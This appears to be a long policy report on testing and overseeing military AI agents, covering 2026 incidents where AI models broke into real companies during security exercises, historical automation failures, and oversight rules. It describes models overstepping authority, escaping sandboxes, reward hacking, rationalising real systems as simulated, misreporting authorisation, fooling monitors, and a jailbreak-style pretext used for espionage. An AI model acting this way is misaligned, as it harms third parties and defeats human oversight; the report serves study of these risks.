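In 2026 several AI developers disclosed that their models had broken into real organisations during security tests. Most of the cases came from "capture the flag" exercises built by Irregular, a firm that tests models for AI developers. In these exercises, a model has to break into a fictional company's computers and find a hidden piece of information. According to Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*, its engineers gave one fictional company a name that happened to match a real but little-known web domain. A mistake also left the exercises connected to the internet, although developers had told the models they had no access. In the vast majority of runs, the models still stayed inside the simulation.

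Google's Gemini entered three companies' systems in May, guessing passwords in one case and using credentials from a public repository in the other two, according to Sabin's *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (2026). According to ABC News' *Meta says its AI model hacked another company* (2026), one of Meta's models exploited a flaw in another company's service, and Meta blamed the incident on a "misconfiguration" by Irregular. OpenAI reported that the same kind of mistake had affected its models. In a separate test, OpenAI models escaped from a closed environment through a previously unknown flaw and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models.

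The developers at first described most of these cases as accidents of testing. According to Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026), Google said that Gemini had caused no damage and had stopped once it determined that the companies were real, and that this was not misalignment. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, called its three cases closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, and said the models had been wrong, "arguably reasonably", about what environment they were in.

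Anthropic later withdrew that explanation. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), it added a fourth case and concluded that the models had shown two faults of their own: biased reasoning (explaining away evidence that their surroundings were real) and recklessness (pursuing the task even when this could do harm). Anthropic also regretted inferring what the models believed from what they wrote about their beliefs.

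Claude Opus 4.7 took about 1,800 actions to attack its fictional target before it found a real company with nearly the same name. It recognised that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise. It then downloaded users' email addresses, read their data and deleted an account. When Anthropic later asked the model whether it had authorisation, it answered yes 75% of the time, but when asked who had granted the authorisation, it answered every time that nobody had.

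Anthropic then reran the model from points in the original attack, changing what it saw.

| What Anthropic added | How often the model acted against the real company |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 69% |
| A record showing that the company was years old | 67% |
| A banner stating that access was not permitted | 23% |
| A note from the operator forbidding access | 0% |

Stating a clear limit on authority made a large difference, while proof that the company was real made almost none. None of the original prompts had stated which systems were in scope. An officer who gives an agent a loose order may also omit its most important part, the limit on the agent's authority.

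That remedy might not have worked on Claude Mythos 5, the model behind the case that worries Anthropic most. It published a malicious package on PyPI, the public library where most Python programmers get their software. Fifteen real systems installed the package in about an hour, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. Early in the run, it had written that doing this on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then reasoned its way to the conclusion that the internet was a simulation, partly because the date on the systems was 2026. In reruns, stronger hints that the internet was real made the model more likely to mention possible harm but did not meaningfully change its actions, and it stopped only when the evidence that the internet was real was unambiguous.

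In another case, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped after identifying the company as real. Anthropic treated this as an encouraging sign in July, but when it reran the model from that point, the model stopped only about 5% of the time. The original result was probably luck, so Google's account of Gemini also warrants caution. Rerunning Gemini's three cases many times would give better evidence than the fact that Gemini stopped.

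The fourth case involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which accidentally made its target unreachable. It tried eight times to abandon the exercise, but a software fault kept it running, and it then broke into a third party's computers. A working way to give up would have been a simple safeguard.

Mistaken internet access can't explain all the unauthorised actions. The UK's AI Security Institute gave models internet access deliberately, and one agent created fake online identities to pressure a person into approving malicious code, ABC News reported. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) confirms that Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions in the institute's tests.

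Anthropic found its first three cases, involving six runs, in a review of about 141,000 runs, and a wider search of 481 million transcripts found nothing else as severe apart from the fourth case. In all four cases, a single copy of the model was working on its assigned task, and Anthropic found no attempt to hide evidence. It considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told the model to attack anything and the usual safeguards are on. However, a cyber command would tell the model to attack, and an agent such as ECHOTRIBBLE's might run without those safeguards.

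### Whether newer models behave better

Anthropic rebuilt the hacking exercise on a simulated internet and made it impossible to solve within the permitted limits. It then counted the runs in which each model did something severely harmful, such as breaking into a third party's system. It also gave the models ordinary programming work that they couldn't finish without trying to leave their sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain them.

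| Model | Severely harmful act in the hacking exercise | Attempt to leave the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

The newest models tried to leave the sandbox far less often than earlier ones. The hacking results are less clear. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did far better than Mythos 5 but worse than Opus 4.6 and 4.7, so Mythos 5 looks like an outlier, and the improvement since then looks like a partial return to earlier levels. The rates are probably higher than they would be in a fixed test, because an automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour.

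Whenever Opus 5 or Mythos 5.1 did something severely harmful, it had already stated, correctly, that its environment was simulated. Models often suspect that they are being tested, so their behaviour in tests is weaker evidence of how they will behave in real use.

Anthropic did not find a definite cause for the bad behaviour but suspects reward hacking, in which a model learns during training to score highly by exploiting flaws in its tasks. In a simplified copy of the Hugging Face attack, none of the eight models in the table attacked the site, but a version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained to reward hack attacked it in 38% of runs. If Anthropic is right, an armed force that trains agents in a badly built combat simulator could teach them the same habit.

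Anthropic also checked its safeguards against the three cases it studied in depth and found that the filters on its public models would have blocked all three. A check that approves or denies each action before it happens would have denied 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the research model's. A monitor that reviews records afterwards flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because it accepted the model's mistaken reasoning that nothing was real. Without that reasoning, it flagged about half. Human reviewers who read an agent's explanation before looking at what it did may make the same error.

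Anthropic's tests before release had missed the problem. None had combined conflicting signs of whether the environment was real with a task that had no permitted solution. Military work can easily produce that combination, for example when a commander wants a result that the rules of engagement don't allow and nobody is sure who owns which computer on the network.

### What tests for military command would have to include

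The Pentagon has promised "rigorous testing" for Agent Network. Richard and colleagues argue that keeping such a promise requires a claim about the system, evidence for it, and an argument that the test evidence applies in the field. They reviewed 240 testing practices from 26 mainly American, British and NATO documents and found that agents weaken the third element most. Established methods assume that testers can specify the inputs in advance, that repeated runs are independent, and that a system stays the same until somebody changes it. Agents undermine these assumptions because they choose their own sources, carry each result into the next step and retain information about past events.

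Richard and colleagues therefore propose ten narrower claims that tests might support. For the port agent, they would look roughly like this.

1. The agent has a defined job, at named ports and with named sensors, and testers have sampled the conditions it will meet there.
2. Testers judge every step. A correct report that rests on a lucky guess counts as a failure.
3. Ordinary software blocks the most dangerous actions, such as flying the drone below a set height, whatever the model requests.
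4. Testers have run the same night many times from the same starting memory, so they know how much the agent's behaviour normally varies and can spot a real change.
5. When behaviour does change, logs and replays show which source or memory was involved, and whether the agent was responding to new intelligence or had misread the order.
6. When staff discover that a radio message was a plant, the correction reaches every summary and sub-agent that relied on it, in time to matter.
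7. Testers have examined the whole team of agents together and do so again whenever its membership changes.
8. They have garbled the messages between agents, and reworded the officer's order, to see what breaks.
9. They have planted known errors and traced how far each one spreads.
10. They watch for behaviour that appears only when the agents work together.

The third claim is probably the easiest to support, because a program can enforce a height limit without understanding the mission. Defining the job is harder. Makers of self-driving cars do something similar when they specify the roads, speeds and weather in which a car may drive itself, but a port under surveillance contains people who would try to deceive the system by creating conditions that the testers never sampled.

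Judging every step takes a lot of work, so testers will be tempted to let another language model do it. Richard and colleagues cite one study in which no such judge performed well across all types of task, and another in which the judges' verdicts changed when researchers reworded the scoring rules without changing their meaning. Richard and colleagues would use these judges to explore and sort results, but not to certify a system.

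Testing agents one at a time can also make them seem safer than they are. In one experiment that Richard and colleagues cite, two models each complied with fewer than 3% of an attacker's harmful requests, but an attacker who used them in combination succeeded 43% of the time. The experiment did not involve a command system. Agents' plans can also conflict without an attacker. A supply plan, a strike plan and a surveillance plan may each be sound on its own but assume that the same unit is in a different place.

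Test results also go out of date, because an agent's behaviour can shift without any change in the software's version number. An officer who takes over a watch inherits the agent's memory, which may mix observations with inferences. Richard and colleagues suggest keeping a frozen copy of the agent that passed, periodically giving it and the current agent the same live material, and comparing what they do. They also want approval to expire after a set period or a measured change in behaviour, and a named owner for any questions the tests could not settle.

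To show with 95% confidence that a serious failure happens in fewer than one watch in 1,000, testers need about 3,000 independent watches without such a failure (0.999^3000 is about 5%). Five runs of a few dozen scenarios would provide far fewer. Hegseth's strategy calls for new models to be in use within 30 days of release, and the Pentagon has cut its independent test office, so testers would have to automate much of this work or settle for weaker claims.

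Richard and colleagues inferred most of these problems from how agents and tests work, not from trials of a military system, and secret programmes may already have solved some of them. They leave open how to test whether people can supervise an agent. Judging whether an officer trusts an agent too much requires knowing how often the agent is wrong. Armed forces would therefore have to measure the agent's error rate first, then give its real reports, including the wrong ones, to the officers who will review them, and repeat both tests when the model changes.

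## Automated systems in war, early warning and espionage

No armed force appears to have published a trial in which officers review a military agent's real reports. The nearest substitute is the record of automated systems that armed forces and spies have already used. Most of these systems were not agents, but their users, like an officer with an agent's report, had to act on a machine's output with little time and limited means of checking it.

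### A false alarm in 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, computers in a bunker south of Moscow reported that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, and then four more. The computers processed signals from Oko, a new group of satellites designed to detect the heat of rocket engines, and rated the warning highly reliable. The duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, had to tell his superiors whether the attack was real.

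Petrov had a few ways to check. Staff watching the satellite images saw no missiles. Ground radar could detect real missiles only some minutes later, once they had risen above the horizon. Petrov also reasoned that an American first strike would involve hundreds of missiles rather than five, and he knew that the satellites were new. He reported a malfunction. In a 2013 interview with the BBC, he said that no rule limited how long he could think, that he had never been sure, and that 23 minutes passed before he knew he was right.

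Sunlight reflecting off high clouds caused the false alarm. The Soviet authorities never published an inquiry, and the story became public only in the 1990s, mainly through Petrov and a retired general, Yuri Votintsev. A different report from Petrov might not have started a war. Russia's mission to the United Nations said in 2006 that a nuclear response would have required confirmation from several systems.

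Petrov, often cited as proof of the value of human judgement, reasoned from the small number of launches reported, which would have misled him if the fault had produced 500 false launches. Something similar happened in the United States in November 1979, when data from a training exercise appeared on live warning screens as a full-scale Soviet attack. Officers found the mistake by contacting the radar and satellite stations directly. A separate source of evidence is a more dependable safeguard than a sceptical officer, though a warning centre needs both.

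### The USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. Seven minutes later the ship shot the airliner down, killing all 290 people aboard.

The ship's Aegis system, which tracks aircraft by radar and guides missiles, had measured the flight correctly. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the US Navy's inquiry, compared the ship's recordings with the crew's memories. The recordings showed an aircraft climbing steadily and transmitting a civilian code, but crew members had told the captain that it was descending and gaining speed. One had also picked up a military code, which probably came from another aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas. Fogarty blamed stress and "scenario fulfillment", in which people who expect an attack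 unconsciously distort the data to fit that expectation.

Kahn and colleagues, who ran the West Point experiment, credit Aegis with too much when they treat this as a case of people rejecting a computer's correct identification. Aegis never identified the aircraft as an airliner. It only supplied figures from which the crew could have worked this out. The control room's large screens showed the aircraft's position but not its altitude, so someone had to read successive numbers off a small display and notice that they were rising.

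The captain had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of a possible threat and deciding to fire. His crew tried to check by radio, but mostly called on a military frequency that the airliner could not receive. The captain of a nearby frigate, USS Sides, later wrote that he had already judged the aircraft harmless.

The inquiry corrected the Pentagon's first public account, which had repeated the crew's mistakes, but the published version omitted that the Vincennes had been inside Iranian waters. The retired chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff acknowledged this in 1992, after *Newsweek* investigated. Even a good official inquiry can be less reliable about decisions that embarrass the government than about the equipment.

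### Patriot batteries in Iraq

In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. On 23 March one destroyed a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew. On 2 April another shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot. Between these incidents, an American F-16 pilot's instruments showed that a radar had locked on to the aircraft. The pilot fired at the radar, which belonged to a Patriot battery, but nobody was hurt.

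A Patriot battery's software classifies what the radar detects, recommends targets and, in automatic mode, can fire unless a person intervenes. In the British case, it classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The crew believed it was heading for them and had at most about a minute to decide whether to fire.

The crew also had few ways to check. The British board of inquiry found that the battery's communications equipment had not arrived, so the crew could not see the wider airspace. The Tornado's identification signal had probably failed. The software's rules for recognising anti-radiation missiles covered types from around the world instead of the threat from Iraq, which made a false match more likely. The crew's training had focused more on recognising generic threats than on recognising false alarms.

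In 2005, a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported on Patriot's performance. It found that the batteries had successfully engaged all nine ballistic missiles they tried to stop. It also found that crews had learned to trust software designed for heavy missile attacks, and it recommended giving the crews more control.

The shortage of real targets made the errors more likely to matter. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, or roughly 4,600 for each ballistic missile that the batteries engaged. If each sortie passed within range of ten batteries, and a battery wrongly attacked a friendly aircraft once in 200,000 encounters, there would be about two such attacks (41,000 × 10 ÷ 200,000). In the war the designers expected, with many enemy missiles to stop, the same error rate would have done little harm relative to the system's benefit. A buyer therefore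 needs to know how common real targets will be as well as how often the system errs.

### Lavender in Gaza

After the Hamas attack of October 2023, Israeli forces bombed Gaza faster than human analysts could have found targets. In April 2024, *+972 Magazine*, an Israeli–Palestinian publication, and its partner *Local Call* reported that software called Lavender had helped find targets. For the report, they interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war.

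According to the officers, Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score for how likely they were to be a militant, based on patterns such as being in particular chat groups or changing phones often. In the first weeks of the war it marked as many as 37,000 people. Another program, "Where's Daddy?", alerted officers when a marked person entered their home. A third, the Gospel, recommended buildings to strike.

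Staff had checked several hundred of Lavender's results by hand and found about 90% correct. If that rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people on it did not belong there. The true number depends on what counts as correct, since people chose the score needed to mark someone as a militant, and officers said it changed with the demand for targets.

One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each person, mostly to confirm that the target was male. At that speed, a single reviewer could approve all 37,000 in about 206 hours, or 26 eight-hour shifts. The officers also said that the army had allowed up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant. People set that limit, so a more accurate program would not have changed it.

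The Israeli army denies using AI to identify militants. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people approved for attack, and said that analysts must examine each target independently. This is partly compatible with the officers' account, since software described as a database can still be used as a target list. The two sides disagree most about whether analysts actually did examine targets independently. The officers are fairly credible because their accounts agree with one another and include details that reflect badly on themselves. But the six officers are anonymous and cannot describe every unit, and no official inquiry appears to have published findings, so their accounts are better evidence of how the checks could fail than of how often they did.

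### Maven in the Iran war

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. O'Connor (2026) reports in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that the two countries used Maven, supplied by the American company Palantir, to help strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours and 13,000 in the first month.

Maven combined radar signals, satellite and drone images and intercepted communications into one picture of the battlefield. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* describes a talk in which the Pentagon's AI chief said Maven also identified the best-placed unit to strike a target and generated options for the attack, including which munitions to use. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, adds that Maven can suggest targets and help staff set priorities for how to hit them.

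Anthropic's language model Claude was part of the system, but accounts of its role conflict. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude "does not directly create targets" but helps intelligence officers identify points of interest. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* states that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. These accounts could both be true if officers turned Claude's suggestions into targets. But The Decoder was summarising earlier reports, and its figure is suspiciously close to the number of targets struck. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that a human makes the final decision. The Next Web reported in June that Amodei did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike on the school in Minab.

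It is hard to judge whether Maven made the bombing more accurate. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data from 2024 in which Maven correctly identified objects about 60% of the time, and less than 30% in bad conditions, compared with 84% for human analysts. These figures are old and cover only one part of the system, image recognition. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) finds no evidence that Maven has reduced harm to civilians. A rise in deaths after Maven's introduction would not show that Maven caused it, because the number and kind of strikes also changed.

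The speed of the strikes did not produce a victory either. In July, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, reportedly told Washington that his forces had mostly exhausted their target list, yet the war continued. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment told O'Connor that leaders had confused the speed and scale of strikes with military success.

### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, at least one American missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Estimates of the dead range from about 150 to more than 180, most of them children. The school stood beside a Revolutionary Guards naval base, on land that had once belonged to it.

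Verified videos and satellite images show precision strikes on the block, including a Tomahawk cruise missile hitting the base. The United States was the only country in the war using Tomahawks. The New York Times found that a fence had separated the school from the base by 2016. Later images showed a sports field, public entrances and walls painted blue and pink.

Most of what is known about how the school became a target comes from officials who spoke anonymously about a preliminary investigation. They told The New York Times that the Defense Intelligence Agency had labelled the building a military target, and that Centcom officers had created coordinates from this outdated data. According to press reports that two dozen senators cited in a letter to the Pentagon, published by the Office of Senator Schiff (2026), an analyst noticed in 2019 that the site seemed to have become a school, but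 recorded this in a tool not connected to the official targeting database. Staff reviewed the site several more times without correcting the database, parts of which date from the 1980s.

People had far longer to check this target than the first day's pace suggests. Albergotti's sources describe the compound as a deliberate target, chosen in advance from a list the United States had compiled over decades. Reviewers would normally have looked at it again 24 to 48 hours before the strike. Target vetting, an optional procedure that tests the underlying intelligence, was also available, but The Decoder reports that it is unclear whether anyone started it.

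Officials initially played down the role of AI, telling The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. Albergotti went further and said AI would probably not have made the mistake, since an internet search could have revealed the school. That is plausible for a system that searches the internet and compares old images with new ones, but a system that relied only on the targeting database would have repeated the mistake.

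In September, however, Bloomberg reported that Pentagon investigators had listed overreliance on AI among the causes, along with old intelligence and staff cuts. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), an article in a partisan newsletter, summarises Bloomberg's findings, but its headline mentions only AI as a cause. Some Centcom staff had apparently expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, and it did not do so for Minab. If that is right, it resembles the errors of omission in Skitka's experiment.

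Other reports say there were warnings. Cohen, in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, reports that senior commanders bypassed alerts that the intelligence on potential targets was badly out of date, including for the strike that hit the school. Two sources said they did so for "expediency". The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) says these alerts were in the Pentagon's platform for developing targets.

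The two accounts may fit together. An alert that a record is seven years old does not show that the building is now a school. If hundreds of records carried the same alert, commanders could easily treat it as routine, and staff might still rely on Maven to identify the records that were wrong. A useful warning would have shown what had changed, for example by displaying the 2018 image of a playground next to the entry for a naval base.

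Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. After the strike, the company gave Maven new functions to re-examine intelligence and flag inconsistencies that human reviewers had missed. This suggests that such a check was technically possible and that nobody had required it before the war, though it does not prove that the earlier product was defective. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for such features in AI tools and so don't get them.

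AI probably did not create the false record of the site. It may have contributed to the strike by letting Centcom plan a day's strikes faster than people could check them, but the compound could have been on the first day's list without Maven. To judge Maven's effect, outsiders would need to know whether it suggested the target, whether it displayed the age of the data, and how long the last reviewer spent on the target.

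### The unpublished inquiry

Cooper ordered a formal investigation in March, after an initial review. It is a "15-6", an administrative inquiry that usually includes sworn statements or interviews and can lead to disciplinary action, according to Reuters (2026). A general outside the chain of command led it, and an official quoted by Lawfare said it would determine how the mistake happened, not whether it did.

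The general reportedly submitted a report in April. In May, Cooper said the investigation was "coming to an end", according to Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026). In July, Centcom was still holding the report. Although an independent officer had written it, the command whose mistakes it examined could delay its release.

Cohen also reports that commanders had not ordered the third stage of the usual battle damage assessment, in which analysts review all available imagery and intelligence. Three sources called this unprecedented for such a notable strike. An American official replied that the formal investigation had replaced that stage, and that the delay came from failures going back years. The sources also said Centcom had restricted access to the interviews, so officers still planning strikes on Iran could not learn from them.

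The government has given little public explanation. Donald Trump first blamed Iran. In July he accepted that old intelligence or an American mistake was possible, but he doubted that there could be a conclusive report. Associated Press (2026) reported that the military had evidence almost immediately that a strike had hit the school.

The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November, according to O'Connor, and does not appear to have done so by 5 December. PressTV's *‘They never came home’* (2026) reports that bereaved families testified at a first civil court hearing in Tehran in late November. PressTV, which the Iranian state owns, also says that Iran has submitted evidence to courts in the United States and four European countries. The families' testimony could help establish who died, but it can't show what Centcom's officers saw on their screens. American courts seldom let lawsuits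 over combat operations proceed far enough for plaintiffs to obtain records of that.

### An agent used for spying

The best-documented use of an AI agent in a real intelligence operation is an attack detected by the agent's developer, Anthropic. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) reports that a group Anthropic believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state used Claude Code, the company's coding agent, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The group broke into a small number of them.

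Human operators chose the targets and built software that divided each attack into small tasks that looked fairly harmless on their own. Copies of Claude then mapped the target's network, looked for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, collected passwords, and sorted the stolen data by its intelligence value. The copies also wrote notes so that the work could continue later. To get around Claude's training, the operators told it that it worked for a security company carrying out a legitimate test.

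Anthropic estimates that the model did 80% to 90% of the work, and that people made four to six important decisions in each campaign, such as whether to move from looking for weaknesses to exploiting them. Between those decisions, the model worked largely unsupervised. The percentage describes only the volume of work. A person who picks a ministry as the target and approves the break-in has made the choices that matter most politically, even if the agent carries out every other step.

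Claude also made mistakes, sometimes reporting passwords that did not work or presenting public information as a secret discovery. The operators had to check its results, which Anthropic considers an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. A false entry on a target list can kill people, while a false password leads only to a failed login and a few lost minutes, so spies can use an unreliable agent long before an army could responsibly use one to nominate targets.

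Nearly all of this comes from Anthropic, which named no victims and published few technical details that outside experts could use to confirm the account. The company also corrected its first announcement, which gave the attack's speed as thousands of requests per second when it was often several per second. However, Anthropic had access to the agent's transcripts, which are better evidence than an operator's memory, and the report damages its product's reputation as well as advertising the product's abilities. The general description is believable, but the 80% to 90% figure is only an estimate.

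Anthropic noticed the campaign in mid-September 2025 and spent ten days investigating it while closing accounts and warning victims. It could do this because the operators were using a commercial service that it monitors. A group running an open-weight model on its own computers would leave no transcripts with the model's developer.

### Which systems were agents

| Case | What the system did | Was it an agent? | Time for a human check | Inquiry |
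|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet warning, 1983 | Reported five missile launches | No | Minutes | None published |
| Vincennes, 1988 | Tracked an aircraft and displayed its data | No | Under four minutes | Published by the US Navy, with omissions |
| Patriot, 2003 | Classified aircraft as missiles; could fire automatically | No | About a minute or less | British and American findings published |
| Lavender, from 2023 | Scored people as suspected militants | No | About 20 seconds, by one officer's account; the army disputes this | None published |
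| Maven, 2026 | Combined data, suggested targets and planned strikes | Not shown to be one in February | A day or more for planned targets, in principle | Reportedly written but not released |
| Espionage, 2025 | Broke into networks and sorted stolen data | Yes | A few decisions per campaign | Developer's own account |

Maven is the hardest to classify. It contained a language model, but public accounts of the first day describe the model summarising documents and suggesting points of interest, not pursuing a goal over many steps. The Pentagon's later Agent Network comes much closer to the definition of an agent.

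The older cases are weak evidence of how a language model will behave, because their software followed fixed rules. Patriot's engineers could find the rule that misclassified the Tornado and narrow it. The espionage campaign and the break-ins during security tests are better evidence about systems that improvise.

The human decisions in these cases are more relevant to agents. In Minab, Gaza and the British Patriot case, a person could approve the attack without seeing evidence that would have contradicted the machine. Petrov could wait for radar, which did not depend on the satellites. An officer who approves an agent's target needs a similarly independent source, not another summary from the same database.

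An agent with access to the 2019 note, recent satellite images and public maps might have prevented the strike on Minab. Giving it that access would conflict with least privilege, because one hijacked agent could then read many more secrets. The agent would need a narrow design that lets it search for reasons not to attack but send information only to a human reviewer. An enemy could also protect a barracks by listing it online as a school. That problem is manageable if a suspicious listing only sends the target to the reviewer, since a false listing would then delay a strike instead of cancelling it.

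### Successes and failures nobody records

These cases are a poor basis for estimating how often automated systems fail. The Vincennes was investigated because 290 people had died, and Patriot because it had killed allied airmen. There is usually no public report when a radar operator correctly ignores a warning or an analyst takes a school off a target list. To the extent that the public record leaves out successes, it makes automation look worse than it is.

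The public record also leaves out failures. A mistaken strike on an empty house may never attract attention, and a strike on the wrong target in a remote area may leave no surviving witnesses. If 1% of the first month's 13,000 targets in Iran were mistakes, there were 130 mistakes, and the public knows the details of very few. Intelligence agencies have even more reason to conceal a failed operation, and the target of a successful one may not know that it happened.

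The Pentagon has reduced its own ability to find such mistakes. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) reports that it ended a programme for limiting civilian harm in 2025. According to Erfan's summary, Bloomberg's investigation found that Centcom's team for this work had shrunk from ten people to one, and that no civilian-harm official had reviewed the Minab site. *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (Turse, 2026) reports that the Pentagon also scrapped a records database and developed an AI assistant to speed up the work. Lewis told O'Connor that the biggest risk lies in whether anyone checks the result afterwards, rather than in whether a person or a machine decides. Without that check, a fall in recorded civilian deaths could reflect either more accurate strikes or fewer people counting.

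American missile warning is better documented. After the false alarms of 1979 and 1980, Senators Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater reported that the system had generated more than 3,700 routine alerts in 18 months, and that officers had evaluated about 150 alerts as possible attacks. Those totals include the alarms that officers handled correctly, so readers can see how unusual the dangerous ones were. Equivalent figures for Maven would include how many targets it suggested, how many of them were rejected by reviewers and why, and how many of the approved ones later proved to be wrong.

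## Oversight rules and how well they are carried out

The four sets of rules that come closest to governing military AI agents are a Pentagon directive on autonomous weapons, security guidance from six cyber agencies, promises about nuclear weapons, and a draft text from United Nations talks. The directive and the UN text are about weapons, and the nuclear promises are mostly about a single decision. Only the cyber agencies' guidance is specifically about AI agents, and it isn't binding.

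### The directive on autonomous weapons

The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09 in 2012 and last revised it in January 2023. It binds the armed forces and the rest of the department, but not the CIA or other civilian agencies. Its general standard is "appropriate levels of human judgment", and it also sets some specific duties. Developers must test a weapon in realistic conditions, including against an enemy who adapts. The weapon must finish its attack within the time and area its commander intended, or else stop or request instructions. Senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before development starts, and a slightly different group must approve it again before it reaches the forces.

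The Pentagon's directive makes large exceptions to its requirement for senior review. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt, as are supervised systems that defend a ship or base against incoming missiles. The deputy defence secretary can also waive the review for an urgent military need. Because the directive is only department policy, the Pentagon can change it without Congress's permission, though it must tell Congress about any change within 30 days.

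The direction of the White House's overdue update is hard to predict. In July, an article on Just Security argued for updating the directive's definitions instead of replacing them. Hegseth's January strategy, which has a passage on responsible AI headed "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism", suggests less interest in new limits.

### Agents that only recommend

In the earlier example, an agent reduced 400 possible targets to three and a commander selected one. Because the commander selected the target, a guided missile that destroys it is at most a semi-autonomous weapon and needs no senior review. The agent needs no senior review either, because it is not a weapon.

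Now suppose the commander sends a drone to one valley with permission to attack any missile launcher it finds there in the next hour. The drone selects its own target, so senior officials must have approved the drone twice, even if the valley contains only three vehicles. Software arguably made more of the decision in the first case, where it ruled out 397 candidates.

The commander must obey the law of armed conflict in both cases. The difference is that nobody has to examine the agent before it influences a strike. Article 36 of the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions might fill this gap for countries that have ratified the protocol, which the United States has not. The article requires them to check the legality of any new "weapon, means or method of warfare", and a targeting agent could count as a method.

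The Pentagon could close the gap by reviewing software according to its effect on a strike. But maps, databases and weather forecasts also affect strikes, and a few senior officials can't review them all. A narrower rule would cover only software that removes candidates from a target list, ranks them, or writes the case for attacking one. Davidovic argues that this sorting largely explains who gets struck, which supports limiting the rule this way. A lower office could handle most reviews and send the hardest to the senior officials.

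### The cyber agencies and the Pentagon

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners say that governments, companies and operators of critical infrastructure should limit AI agents to low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never give them broad access to sensitive data or critical systems. The National Security Agency, which helped write the advice, is part of the Pentagon. A month later, the Pentagon announced Agent Network to help commanders choose targets.

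The agencies' main reason is that security methods are not yet adequate for agents. Tools for protecting agents have gaps, and the relevant standards are immature. Agents may behave differently during evaluations and can work faster than people can monitor them. Controls designed for human staff don't always work for agents.

One of the agencies' hypothetical cases shows how several ordinary weaknesses can combine. A company lets an agent approve purchases and gives it broad access to payments, email and contracts. It checks these permissions only once, when the agent starts work. An attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent uses and uses it to change contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent made every change. In a military headquarters, an attacker might similarly use a compromised weather-report tool to change a target list.

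Hegseth's reasoning starts instead from the risks of delay. An armed force that waits for mature standards may face an enemy that didn't wait, and it will have learned less about how agents behave in the field. The Pentagon also says that commanders stay in charge of every decision.

The experiments on reviewers show that people often miss errors in what a machine shows them and are worse at noticing what it leaves out. This makes it hard to reconcile the two positions by calling target nomination low-risk because a person approves each strike. A better defence of the Pentagon is that armed forces accept dangers in war that a company shouldn't. This is a fair reason to take some risks with cyber defence, where waiting can do harm and staff can often reverse a mistake. It is less persuasive for reading intercepted messages, because war also gives an enemy more reason to hijack the agent.

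The agencies seem to expect some organisations to exceed their limit. They recommend that several AI agents agree before a moderate-stakes action, and that a person also approve high-stakes actions. A low-risk task should seldom need either safeguard. Agreement between agents is weak protection if they are copies of one model.

Trial results and error rates would settle the disagreement, but the agencies have not reported trials of the controls they recommend, and the Pentagon has not released error rates for Agent Network. Until it does, the agencies have the better case on target nomination, because a commander who relies on the system can't know how much risk the extra speed brings.

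### Promises about nuclear weapons

Governments' clearest promises of human control concern nuclear weapons. Shanahan, a retired American general, led Project Maven in its early years. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025), he notes that the key words of the 2022 American promise, "informing and executing", also appear in a UN working paper that Britain, France and the United States submitted that year. That working paper did not mention AI.

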